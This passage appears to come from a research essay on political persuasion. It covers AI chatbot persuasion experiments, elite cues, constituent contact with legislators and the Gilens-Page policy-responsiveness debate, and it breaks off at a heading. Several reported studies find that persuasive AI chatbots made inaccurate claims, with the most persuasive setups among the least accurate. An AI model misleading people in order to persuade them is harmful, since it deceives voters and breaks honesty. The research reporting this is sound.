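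Conversation seems to persuade people more than a single message does. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the *Science* version that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little benefit from tailoring, which added less than a point. The two studies disagree about interaction, but Hackenburg and colleagues' British study is far larger and probably deserves more weight.

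Models persuaded people mostly through the number of factual claims they made. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values were less effective. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The researchers rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall, but the most persuasive set-ups were among the least accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A campaign therefore has no obvious need to lie, although insisting on accuracy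 may make its chatbot less persuasive if it then has fewer things to say.

Candidate choice again proved harder to influence than policy opinions, at least in the United States. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*, which included 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People who already liked its candidate moved slightly, and opponents moved more. The pro-Harris model shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found shifts of around 10 points among opponents. American views of Harris and Trump may have been more settled. Models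 arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had instructed every model to stick to facts.

The newest experiments compare AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested it against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and against professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

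Speed explains much of that lead. The AI wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at noticing which claims were false.

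The same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, a much longer gap than in the earlier work. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. So a single conversation, even with the best persuader available, has only a small effect after most of a year, and a campaign that needs lasting support would have to keep talking to people.

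All these conversations took place in paid surveys. The 2026 experiments measured some real behaviour, but they weren't field trials, and they don't show how many people would spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about tax without being paid. I expect very few would. The participants also heard from only one side at a time. In a dispute over taxing AI companies, both sides could use chatbots, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the firms building the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

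### Support for sharing the gains

Evidence on redistribution suggests that it may be hard to win public support for sharing a new technology's profits, even though most people would like to be richer. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues gave Americans interactive information about income inequality, top tax rates and growth, and the estate tax, which the US government levies on large inheritances. Participants became much more concerned about inequality, but their support for most taxes and transfers hardly changed.

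The estate tax was the exception. Learning how few people leave enough money to owe it doubled support for the tax. That fact concerns a particular policy and shows most readers that they won't pay. Readers who see a chart of rising inequality have to work out for themselves which policy would help and whether it would cost them anything. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute the weak effects elsewhere partly to people not connecting a social problem with the policies meant to address it, and to low trust in government. People can be angry about inequality and still doubt that the government would spend the money well.

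Similarly, politicians' opinions on policy barely changed when they learned that they had misjudged their constituents' finances. For both audiences, describing the problem seems to work less well than explaining the remedy. An advocate of a yearly payment from AI profits might do better to explain who would pay, who would receive it and how the money would reach them. This is an inference from one tax, and I wouldn't put the odds much above even that it holds for a new and unfamiliar payment.

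Warnings about automation have also done little to build support for sharing its benefits. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) found that telling Americans about the threat of automation didn't change their policy preferences. In *Attitudes Toward Automation and the Demand for Policies Addressing Job Loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues ran experiments in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. Information about the costs and benefits of automation changed how fair people considered a firm's decision to automate, but their preferences about government policy changed little.

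To test whether urgency changes people's views, Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gave Americans forecasts that put the arrival of transformative AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. An earlier date made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs to automation, but made no meaningful difference to their support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need.

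Some people who want the government to act may want it to slow new technology down rather than share the benefits. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues studied workers in Spain, most of whom thought new technology was good for their workplace. Workers who feared that it would displace them preferred policies that would slow it down, and were not much more likely than others to ask for compensation or social insurance.

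This is a problem for anyone hoping to use fear of job losses to win support for sharing, because a campaign that alarms people about AI could lead them to support slowing it instead. A frightened worker may reasonably prefer keeping a job to receiving a cheque, particularly if the job is certain and the cheque depends on a future government. But slowing a technology also delays the gains that a government could share.

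The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues points to the same difficulty. Warnings about jobs did best. Messages about inequality, the theme closest to sharing the benefits, were among those people more often picked as least persuasive, although adults aged 25 to 34 responded to them strongly. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about work but rarely linked the risk to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign that warns about jobs would therefore also have to persuade people that the government should share the proceeds.

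The automation experiments are limited because participants mostly read a short text once. Longer conversations have changed opinions on many other policies, so they might do so here. Even so, I think the results should lower expectations, because several teams in different countries have changed what people believe about inequality or automation, but only the estate tax result shows a large change in support for a way of sharing wealth.

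### From opinion to action

An official wondering whether voters will reward a policy sees votes, letters and donations, and perhaps a poll. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions of this kind directly. Across two studies, 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI about one of eight real petitions or about something non-political. They counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

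The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, which are large effects for about seven minutes of typing. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Focusing on information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, adding 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, including helping people plan what they would do and asking for small commitments first, added 23.7 points.

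Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of effect. I would read this cautiously, because the comparison in the second study rests on eight strategies with fairly similar effects on signing, so a correlation would be hard to detect. It is more useful to know that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't support the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A campaign for sharing may therefore have two separate jobs that need different messages for different audiences. If most people already like the idea of a payment, giving them more facts about it could be a waste of money.

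Persuasion can also raise donations at first, but the effect can fade. In the contest with professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, summarises a 2026 test of ten prominent climate messages. Several moved attitudes by one to four points, but none raised donations to environmental causes.

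To see where people drop out, suppose a campaign invites a million people to talk with a chatbot about a bill that shares AI profits, hoping they will write to their representatives in favour of it.

| Stage | Rate | People left | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive an invitation | – | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Hold the conversation | 1% | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Sign a petition they would not otherwise have signed | 19.7% | 1,970 | Measured in a paid survey |
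| Also write to their representative | 5% | About 100 | Assumed |

Only the highest rate in the table was measured, and it may not hold for unpaid volunteers. People who accept such an invitation would probably be more sympathetic than average. That could raise the effect, since existing supporters responded most, or lower it, if many would have signed anyway. The weakest assumption is the first, that one person in a hundred accepts the invitation. If only one in a thousand does, the million invitations produce ten letters, and no improvement in the chatbot's arguments could make up the difference.

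Where the letter-writers live matters, as it does with persuaded voters. If the campaign invited people in only five districts, each representative would get about 20 letters on the same bill, perhaps in the same week.

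## How elites and the public influence each other

In the imagined campaign for sharing AI profits, five representatives each received about 20 letters. If letters like those change votes, some of the money a campaign spends on persuading citizens also helps persuade officials. A representative who publicly supports a bill may also persuade constituents. If either effect is strong, counting only the people a campaign speaks to would understate its influence.

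### How leaders' positions reach voters

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of the downward path in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have no settled opinion on most policies. They pick up arguments and slogans that start with politicians, experts and journalists, reject some that clash with their values, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind. A message therefore has to pass two stages:

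Chance that a message changes someone's view = chance of receiving it × chance of accepting it once received

People who follow politics receive more messages, but they are also better at spotting the ones that conflict with their values. Suppose a politician argues for a tax that conflicts with voters' values. In this example, which uses invented figures, inattentive voters have a 10 per cent chance of hearing the argument and a 90 per cent chance of accepting it if they hear it, so 9 per cent change their minds. Very attentive voters have a 90 per cent chance of hearing it and a 10 per cent chance of then accepting it, so 9 per cent of them also change their minds. Voters in between have a 50 per cent chance of hearing it and a 50 per cent chance of then accepting it, so 25 per cent change their minds.

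How the public responds to leaders depends largely on whether those leaders agree. When they do, attentive people hear no warning to resist, so they follow the leaders most closely. When leaders divide, attentive people follow their own side, and their opinions move apart. Zaller's best-known example was the Vietnam War. While American leaders mostly backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. After liberal politicians turned against it, attentive liberals did too.

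Voters usually agree with the politicians they vote for. This could be because they choose politicians who share their views, or because they adopt the views of politicians they already like. Gabriel Lenz tried to separate these explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) by comparing the same people's survey answers before and after an issue became prominent in a campaign. Voters seldom switched to a politician who shared their policy views, and more often adopted the views of the politician they already supported. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites a similar result by Hill and Huber (2019), whose participants moved towards their own party's position after learning how each party had voted on a bill in Congress.

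Repeated surveys can't show why voters followed a politician's position. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, point out that politicians usually announce a position and argue for it at the same time. The argument may persuade voters, or they may defer to the politician. When they defer, the announcement works as an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader or party that people use to form an opinion.

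To tell the two apart, Broockman and Butler worked with eight Midwestern Democratic state legislators in the United States, who sent their constituents official letters with randomly varied content. In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to voters about issues on which they didn't already agree with him. A week later, these voters were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him than similar voters who had received no letter.

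The second experiment involved seven legislators and 17 issues, including a higher minimum wage and a state-run pension plan open to private workers. Some voters received a letter about local services that took no position. Others received a letter that stated the legislator's position with barely any justification, or one that added several paragraphs of argument. The barely justified letter reduced the share of voters who disagreed with the position by about 7 percentage points. The longer letter had a smaller estimated effect, though chance could easily explain the difference. Voters who had disagreed with the legislator's position thought no worse of the legislator after reading it.

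Broockman and Butler see this as evidence of deference, but they accept that some voters may not have read the longer arguments. The practical lesson for an advocate is much the same either way. If a legislator wrote to 10,000 voters who didn't yet agree, the first experiment suggests that about 650 more would agree a week later. An advocate would gain this support in addition to the legislator's own vote, but only if the legislator were willing to take a public position. The effect may not last, since the researchers didn't measure opinions again after the first week. All eight legislators had volunteered for the experiment and wrote about positions they already held.

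### When the leader is on the other side

In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt write that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have found that party cues influence policy opinions. If people stopped listening to arguments once they knew their leader's position, a public campaign against that position would waste money.

In 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether arguments persuade voters less when their party's leader disagrees. They surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The survey covered 24 policies, according to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023). On each policy, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that waterboarding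 rarely produces reliable intelligence, and some of those also read that Trump supported waterboarding. Across the policies, the arguments changed opinions by a similar amount whether or not participants also saw that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly repeated the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the main results.

A hostile leader can still offset an argument's effect. Leaders' positions also changed opinions in the experiment, and the effects of arguments and leaders' positions seem to add together. Suppose an argument for a yearly payment raises a voter's support by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the leader's opposition lowers it by 0.4. The voter's support stays the same even though the argument had its full effect. The experiment presented leaders' positions without the supporting talking points that partisan media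 usually supply, so a real leader's opposition could be harder to overcome.

However, cues may be weaker in everyday life than in surveys. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested party positions as they appear in news coverage and found that most people's policy views barely changed. Along with a party's position, news reports include a lot of other information that surveys often leave out.

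### How citizens' views reach officials

One of the best tests of whether the public influences elites concerned the sharing of a windfall. In 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals, including a one-time tax rebate paid for by a budget surplus from natural resource revenue. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

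The poll results made legislators follow opinion in their districts, so results showing that a district disliked the rebate would have pushed its legislator to oppose it. An advocate should therefore check a poll's results before giving them to an official.

Legislators might also pass such information to colleagues, as Zelizer found with briefings. Coppock's early reanalysis suggested that this almost doubled the poll's total effect, but in *Information Spillovers* (2016) he reported a coding error and withdrew the conclusion. The corrected data don't show whether legislators who hadn't received the poll results changed their votes.

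Calls from constituents can also influence legislators' votes. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, describes an experiment that he and Rick Cole ran in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned residents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The researchers randomly chose which legislators would receive calls and set a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls for each. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

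The larger targets had no more effect than 22 calls. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most subjects that a few calls may be enough to influence them. If so, the 20 letters per representative in the chatbot example might have more effect than one would expect, although a letter may count for less than a call. Bergan also expects smaller effects on well-publicised, partisan issues, and a tax on AI profits could start out obscure and become one.

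Raising one legislator's chance of voting yes by 12 percentage points is far from enough to pass a bill, since doing the same with five legislators would add only 0.6 of a vote on average. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that changing the outcome of a vote takes 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in the US Congress. These figures are rough guesses, because the post counts only two randomised trials of such campaigns and rates none of the evidence as strong.

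Constituents seem to have less influence on ordinary votes, when there is no fresh poll or burst of calls. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, found that legislators followed their own ideology 72 per cent of the time when it conflicted with citizens' preferences.

### What officials think the public wants

Public opinion can't put pressure on an official who misjudges it. The New Mexico experiment suggests that a poll can correct the mistake, but later attempts failed. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to see estimates of opinion in their own districts on an online dashboard. Despite extensive outreach, only 11 per cent looked at it in the first experiment and 2.3 per cent in the second. Those who looked were no better afterwards at judging what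 their constituents thought.

The results may have differed because Butler and Nickerson sent figures on a specific, little-known proposal just before legislators had to vote on it. The dashboard covered familiar disputes such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, on which legislators probably thought they already knew their districts' opinions. A poll may therefore help most while an issue is new. Payments from AI profits might be new enough for now, but an advocate should still take the figures to the official in person.

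The starkest evidence that elites misjudge the public comes from foreign policy. Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites, who included officials, congressional staff, academics and journalists, estimated public support on 24 questions. They consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. On average, 80 per cent underestimated support for policies that engaged the United States with the world, and 93 per cent overestimated support for policies that withdrew it. The correlation between their estimates and actual public opinion was only 0.06, so they could barely tell popular policies from unpopular ones.

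An experiment within the surveys shows how elites can miss most of a real change in public opinion. Participants read about a possible military intervention that NATO either supported or opposed. NATO's support raised the American public's backing by 19 percentage points, but the elites' estimates of public backing rose by only 4. Members of the public estimated public opinion more accurately than the elites did. Officials closer to electoral politics did no better than other elites.

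Elites estimate public opinion more accurately on domestic policy than on foreign policy. In the domestic policy studies that Kertzer and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between elites' estimates and actual opinion ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. When people in politics misjudge opinion on domestic issues, they tend to assume that the public agrees with them. The Niskanen Center reports that Alexander Furnas found this among unelected elites, including government officials, lobbyists and journalists. Foreign policy elites instead relied on a stereotype of the public, and even those who favoured engagement thought the public opposed it.

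Either error could affect a plan to share a technology's gains. An official who dislikes the plan may assume that voters do too. A sympathetic official may never propose it, having often heard that voters hate "handouts". Evidence of public support could make the sympathetic official more willing to propose the plan without changing anyone's opinion of it. Constituent contact can also mislead officials, because the people who call are rarely typical. In Michigan, the callers were residents who had heard a favourable description of the bill and agreed to support it.

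### The public as a thermostat

What the government does also affects what people ask for next. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat calls for heat while a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In the same way, people ask for more of a policy while there is less than they want, and their demand falls as the government provides it:

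Demand for more = preferred level of policy − current level of policy

Wlezien found this pattern in Americans' opinions on spending for defence and a group of social programmes. Suppose, for example, that people want a yearly payment of $1,000 on average and receive $200. The gap is $800, and most people tell a pollster that the payment should rise. If the government then raises it to $900, the gap shrinks to $100 and far fewer people ask for more. An official who sees only the second poll might conclude that the public has turned against the payment, even though people like it as much as before.

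A small early success could therefore weaken the pressure for a larger one. If the government first raised the payment to $600, that would close half the gap, and some supporters might stop campaigning. A cut would strengthen the pressure. The model's prediction is less clear when people change their preferred level. If receiving $600 convinces them that $1,500 would be affordable, demand rises even though the payment has gone up.

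Wlezien's thermostat model is compatible with Lenz's finding that voters follow their leaders. If a president expands a programme, Lenz's work suggests that the president's supporters will come to favour it, whereas Wlezien's suggests that the public will want less further expansion. Both can happen if supporters approve of the new level but do not want to go beyond it, while opponents think the government has already gone too far. Pollsters could usefully ask separately how large the payment should be and whether it should go up or down. The thermostat model assumes that people notice what the government has done, which is doubtful for a small or complicated benefit.

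### Party signals and whom to approach first

When leaders of opposing parties take different sides on an issue, they can turn it into a party dispute even if most people have no firm view on it. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes earlier findings that the gap between Republicans and Democrats in such disputes tends to be greatest among the college-educated. This fits Zaller's account, because college-educated people notice where their party's leaders stand and know how to defend their side. They may also be more likely to write to their representatives, so officials could think the public is more divided than it is.

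Support for a new technology can depend on the messenger's party. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. It compared messengers from a person's own party with messengers from the other party. Rearranging its averages shows how each messenger affected people in both parties, on a scale from 0 to 10.

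| Messenger's party | Democrats' support | Republicans' support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 5.95 | 3.48 | 2.47 |
| Republican | 5.54 | 3.85 | 1.69 |

If the two groups are equal in size, average support is about 4.7 with either messenger. But the gap between the parties is almost a third smaller with a Republican messenger. Republican supporters were the more sceptical group to begin with. A bill that needs votes from both parties may depend more on that gap than on the average.

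Messengers who surprise their own side may be particularly useful. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst had participants listen to speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and to the same speeches read by an actor. The leaders were more persuasive than the actor only when they gave members of their own party an unexpected message. By that logic, a conservative leader might win more new support for payments from AI profits than a progressive one, but would probably be harder to recruit.

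Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic suggests some caution about using politicians to persuade the public. In the experiments in *Endorsements vs. information*, partisan endorsers often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement divided people. Expert guidance and non-partisan information often helped and rarely had that effect. But *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) estimates that a $100,000 advertising campaign showing YouTube users clips of Trump recommending the vaccine led to 103 extra vaccinations per treated county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. The statistical evidence is weak (a one-tailed p-value of 0.097), but the trial measured actual vaccinations, whereas the other experiments mostly measured intentions.

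For a sharing bill, this favours quiet talks with respected figures in both parties before a large public campaign, starting with the party whose voters are more sceptical. Once the bill is associated with one party, the other party's leaders have a reason to oppose it, and their supporters will hear about that opposition alongside every argument for the bill. During the talks, experts could explain the policy to the public without tying it to a party. However, officials may refuse to commit themselves until they see public support, so a campaign that waited for them might never start. The experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand suggests that a campaign could still persuade people after leaders had taken sides. Nobody seems to have directly tested holding the talks first, so the case for it rests on combining results from quite different subjects.

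### Testing whether one audience moves the other

A direct test would change opinion in one audience and measure the effect on the other. Broockman and Butler tested elites' influence on the public this way, by changing what legislators told constituents and then surveying those constituents. The evidence on the public's influence on elites is less direct. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a poll and Bergan and Cole arranged calls to legislators, but neither experiment began by changing what the public thought.

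Researchers could fill the gap by running a public campaign in randomly chosen districts while a bill is pending. They would survey citizens before and after the campaign, ask each legislator to estimate support in the district, and record how each one votes. If citizens' support rose but legislators' estimates didn't, the campaign would need to make that support more visible, perhaps through calls to legislators. If the estimates rose but votes stayed the same, legislators would have noticed the change in opinion and decided not to act on it.

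If half of the legislators in such a test would vote for the bill anyway, researchers would need about 270 in each group to detect a 12-point effect reliably, according to a standard calculation. Almost no American state legislature has that many members in total. Researchers could manage with fewer if party and past votes predicted most of the result, but they would probably still have to run the same campaign in several states.

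## Whose preferences government policy follows

Political scientists have mostly studied past policy decisions instead of running trials. They collect old poll questions about proposed policies, note who favoured each proposal, and check whether the government adopted it. The best-known data of this kind, on the United States, led to the conclusion that the wishes of average citizens make almost no difference, which is bleak for anyone planning a public campaign. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that the data can't support that conclusion, though they can't support the opposite one either.

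### From polls to policies

Martin Gilens, a political scientist, collected 1,779 proposed changes in US federal policy. Pollsters had asked a national sample whether it favored or opposed each one between 1981 and 2002. Gilens used the polls' income breakdowns to estimate support among low-income, middle-income and affluent Americans, represented by the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. He and his assistants then searched news reports and official records to see whether the government adopted each change within four years of the poll.

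Researchers usually analyse such data with a simple equation:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + error

Policy is 1 if the government adopted the proposal and 0 if it didn't, so the equation predicts the chance of adoption. β (beta) measures responsiveness, or how much that chance rises with support. If β is 0.5, a proposal with 70 per cent support is 10 percentage points more likely to be adopted than one with 50 per cent. α (alpha) is the chance of adoption with no support, and the error term covers everything else.

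β is an average over many policies, so it doesn't give the leverage of one more supporter. It also shows only that opinion and policy go together, and part of that link may come from voters following politicians.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) put three possible influences on policy into one equation: the opinions of middle-income people, the opinions of affluent people, and how many powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed each proposal.

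| Whose position | β when analysed alone | β when analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

"Testing Theories of American Politics" (Gilens and Page, 2014) concludes that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on US government policy. Middle-income Americans often got the policies they wanted, but on this account that was because affluent Americans wanted the same things.

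Even if the result were right, it would not show how much an official's support matters, because it compares two groups of citizens. Gilens and Page call the affluent "economic elites", but a household at the 90th income percentile made only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so persuading such people is mostly public outreach.

Public campaigns could still influence a government that listened only to the affluent. Enns cites earlier research finding that income groups tend to change their opinions in the same direction. If a campaign raised support by five points among rich and poor alike, such a government would still have a reason to act. It would be a much bigger obstacle to a campaign whose proposal appeals to most people but not to the affluent, as many plans for sharing gains might.

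### Winning and having influence

Early critics asked how often the affluent got their way. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or almost 90 per cent. On the other 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times (53 per cent) and the middle 87 times (47 per cent), which hardly looks like domination by the affluent. Bashir (2015) had reported the same 47 per cent for the middle.

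But the split is a poor measure of influence, because most proposals fail and the middle was more often the side that wanted no change. The government adopted 40 of the 107 proposals that only the affluent favoured (37 per cent) and 20 of the 78 that only the middle favoured (26 per cent). If it had adopted both kinds at the overall rate of 32 per cent, the affluent would have got the outcome they wanted about 87 times, not 98. The affluent therefore did somewhat better than the split suggests, although with so few cases chance could explain much of the difference.

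For people who want to share gains, the number of proposals adopted matters more than the total number of wins, which includes blocked proposals. Of middle-income Americans' 87 wins, 67 came from blocking proposals they opposed. In more than two decades of polling data, the government adopted only 20 proposals that a middle-income majority favoured and an affluent majority opposed. Low-income Americans did even worse, mainly because the other two groups blocked much of what they wanted.

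But the affluent didn't always want conservative policies. Of the proposals that passed with the affluent in favour and the middle class opposed, Branham and colleagues classified 15 as conservative and 8 as liberal. The liberal ones included wider access to an abortion pill.

Bashir also tested the equation on artificial data in which middle-income opinion had a true β of about 0.4. In more than 20 per cent of trials, Gilens and Page's method estimated the effect as essentially zero. Gilens replied that the artificial data didn't match the real data, and that a strong correlation between two predictors doesn't violate the method's assumptions. He was right on the second point, since correlation makes estimates less certain but doesn't make the method invalid. Gilens and Page also answered their critics on the website Good Authority in 2016, listing five ways they thought the critics were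 wrong.

Researchers also disagreed about what it means when average citizens get their way because others agree with them. Enns (2015) argued that middle-income voters tolerate politicians who ignore them because policy usually matches what those voters want anyway. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that he had always distinguished a group's influence from the match between its wishes and policy, since a group can get what it wants without having caused it.

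The two were partly answering different questions. A voter who cares only about today's policies may reasonably be satisfied if they match her preferences by coincidence. But the coincidence lasts only while affluent and middle-income citizens want the same things, and a transformative technology could change that. If AI raised the value of shares and lowered wages, affluent households that own shares might come to oppose taxes that most other people wanted. The outcome would then show whether middle-income citizens had any influence of their own.

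### How selecting disagreements misleads

When two groups nearly always agree, it is hard to tell which one the government follows. In Gilens's data, the correlation between middle-income and affluent support is 0.94. Before his work with Page, Gilens had tried to solve this problem by keeping only the proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points, and other researchers adopted the method. Enns found that it can make an influential group look powerless, even though it seems sensible to look only at disagreements to see who prevails.

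An invented example with four proposals shows how. Suppose every proposal's chance of adoption starts at 15 points, and the government gives equal weight to low-income and affluent citizens, so that every six extra points of support from either group add one point. Suppose also that proposals that appeal more to the affluent get a 15-point bonus, perhaps because business lobbies happen to favour them.

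| Proposal | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Affluent people support policies A and B more than low-income people do. From A to B, low-income support rises by 30 points and the chance of adoption rises by 10 points. Low-income people support policies C and D more than affluent people do, and both figures rise by the same amounts from C to D.

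When all four are ordered by low-income support, at 20, 40, 50 and 70 per cent, their chances of adoption are 40, 25, 50 and 35 per cent. The best-fitting straight line is exactly flat, so an analyst would report that low-income citizens had no influence. In order of affluent support, the chances are 25, 40, 35 and 50 per cent. That line rises by 4.6 points for every 10 points of support, although the rise within each pair is only 3.3. The analysis misses the influence of low-income citizens and exaggerates that of affluent citizens, even though the government treated both groups equally.

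This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within separate sets of cases disappears or reverses in the combined set. It happens here because the proposals that get the bonus are also the ones that low-income people like less, so they fall towards the left of the low-income line and raise that end of it. Keeping only large disagreements makes this worse, because the two sets then overlap much less than when small disagreements are included.

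Enns showed that the same thing happens in Gilens's data. He first created artificial data in which both groups had equal influence, analysed them with Gilens's method, and got almost exactly Gilens's results. He then tested the 723 real proposals on which low-income and affluent support differed by more than 10 points. In one test, he dropped proposals until the two sets covered the same range of support equally. In another, he kept all 723 and added a term for the bonus to the equation. The estimates of β below use a different scale from Gilens and Page's.

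| Analysis | Low-income β | Affluent β |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens's original | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Artificial data with equal influence, analysed in Gilens's way | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real data, two sets balanced | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Real data, bonus included | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The evidence on middle-income Americans is less consistent. Balancing the sets raised their β from about zero to 0.66, but including the bonus raised it only to 0.25, which isn't statistically significant.

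The method also gives implausible results for other groups. Researchers who used it to compare men and women found that policy ignored women's wishes or even moved against them. When Enns applied it to political parties, he found no sign that federal policy followed the wishes of Democrats or independents over more than two decades. These results also changed once he accounted for the paradox.

### Why the corrected figures don't show equality

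Enns warns against reading the last two rows of the table as proof that rich and poor have equal influence. He created additional artificial data in which the government followed only the affluent, and the corrected method still gave both groups a β of about 0.3. It gave the same result when the government followed only low-income citizens.

The four invented proposals have the same problem, because both groups' support rises by 30 points from A to B and from C to D. A government that ignored low-income citizens and gave a bonus of about 8 points instead of 15 could produce the same four chances, so nobody could use the table to tell the two governments apart.

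Simpson's paradox doesn't directly explain the 2014 result, because Gilens and Page used all 1,779 proposals. Another weakness is that their equation, before adjustment, implied that more support from average citizens made adoption less likely, which they called implausible. They blamed errors that affect both groups' answers to the same poll question, such as the effect of a news story that week. They estimated that such errors produced 17 per cent of the overlap between middle-income and affluent opinion, and removed that share.

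Enns argues that the estimate is too high, because ordinary sampling error and real changes of opinion would also have contributed to it. He repeated a similar analysis of all three income groups from Gilens's book, using 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. More than half of the combinations either showed significant positive influence for low- or middle-income citizens or produced the implausible negative figures again. When he instead corrected the 2014 equation for random error, using Gilens's published figures, β was 0.98 for middle-income opinion and −0.18 for affluent opinion. That result isn't credible either, and a method whose results can reverse after a reasonable change of assumptions can't settle who has influence.

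Enns therefore stopped trying to separate income groups and treated the public as one body, which he compared with business groups and mass-membership groups such as unions. In his estimates, moving from the least to the most popular proposal multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22 (a coefficient of 3.11), and moving from the strongest business opposition to the strongest business support multiplies them by about 11 (2.37). The difference between these two coefficients is not statistically significant. The coefficient for mass-membership groups was 1.11.

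This is good evidence that popular proposals are more likely to become policy, even after allowing for what organised business wants. It doesn't show that citizens have equal influence, because the opinions of the whole public have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the affluent. Policy would therefore appear to follow the public even if politicians cared only about the richest tenth. The evidence removes a reason for campaigners to give up on public opinion, but it doesn't measure how much influence a citizen has.

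### What the bonus might be

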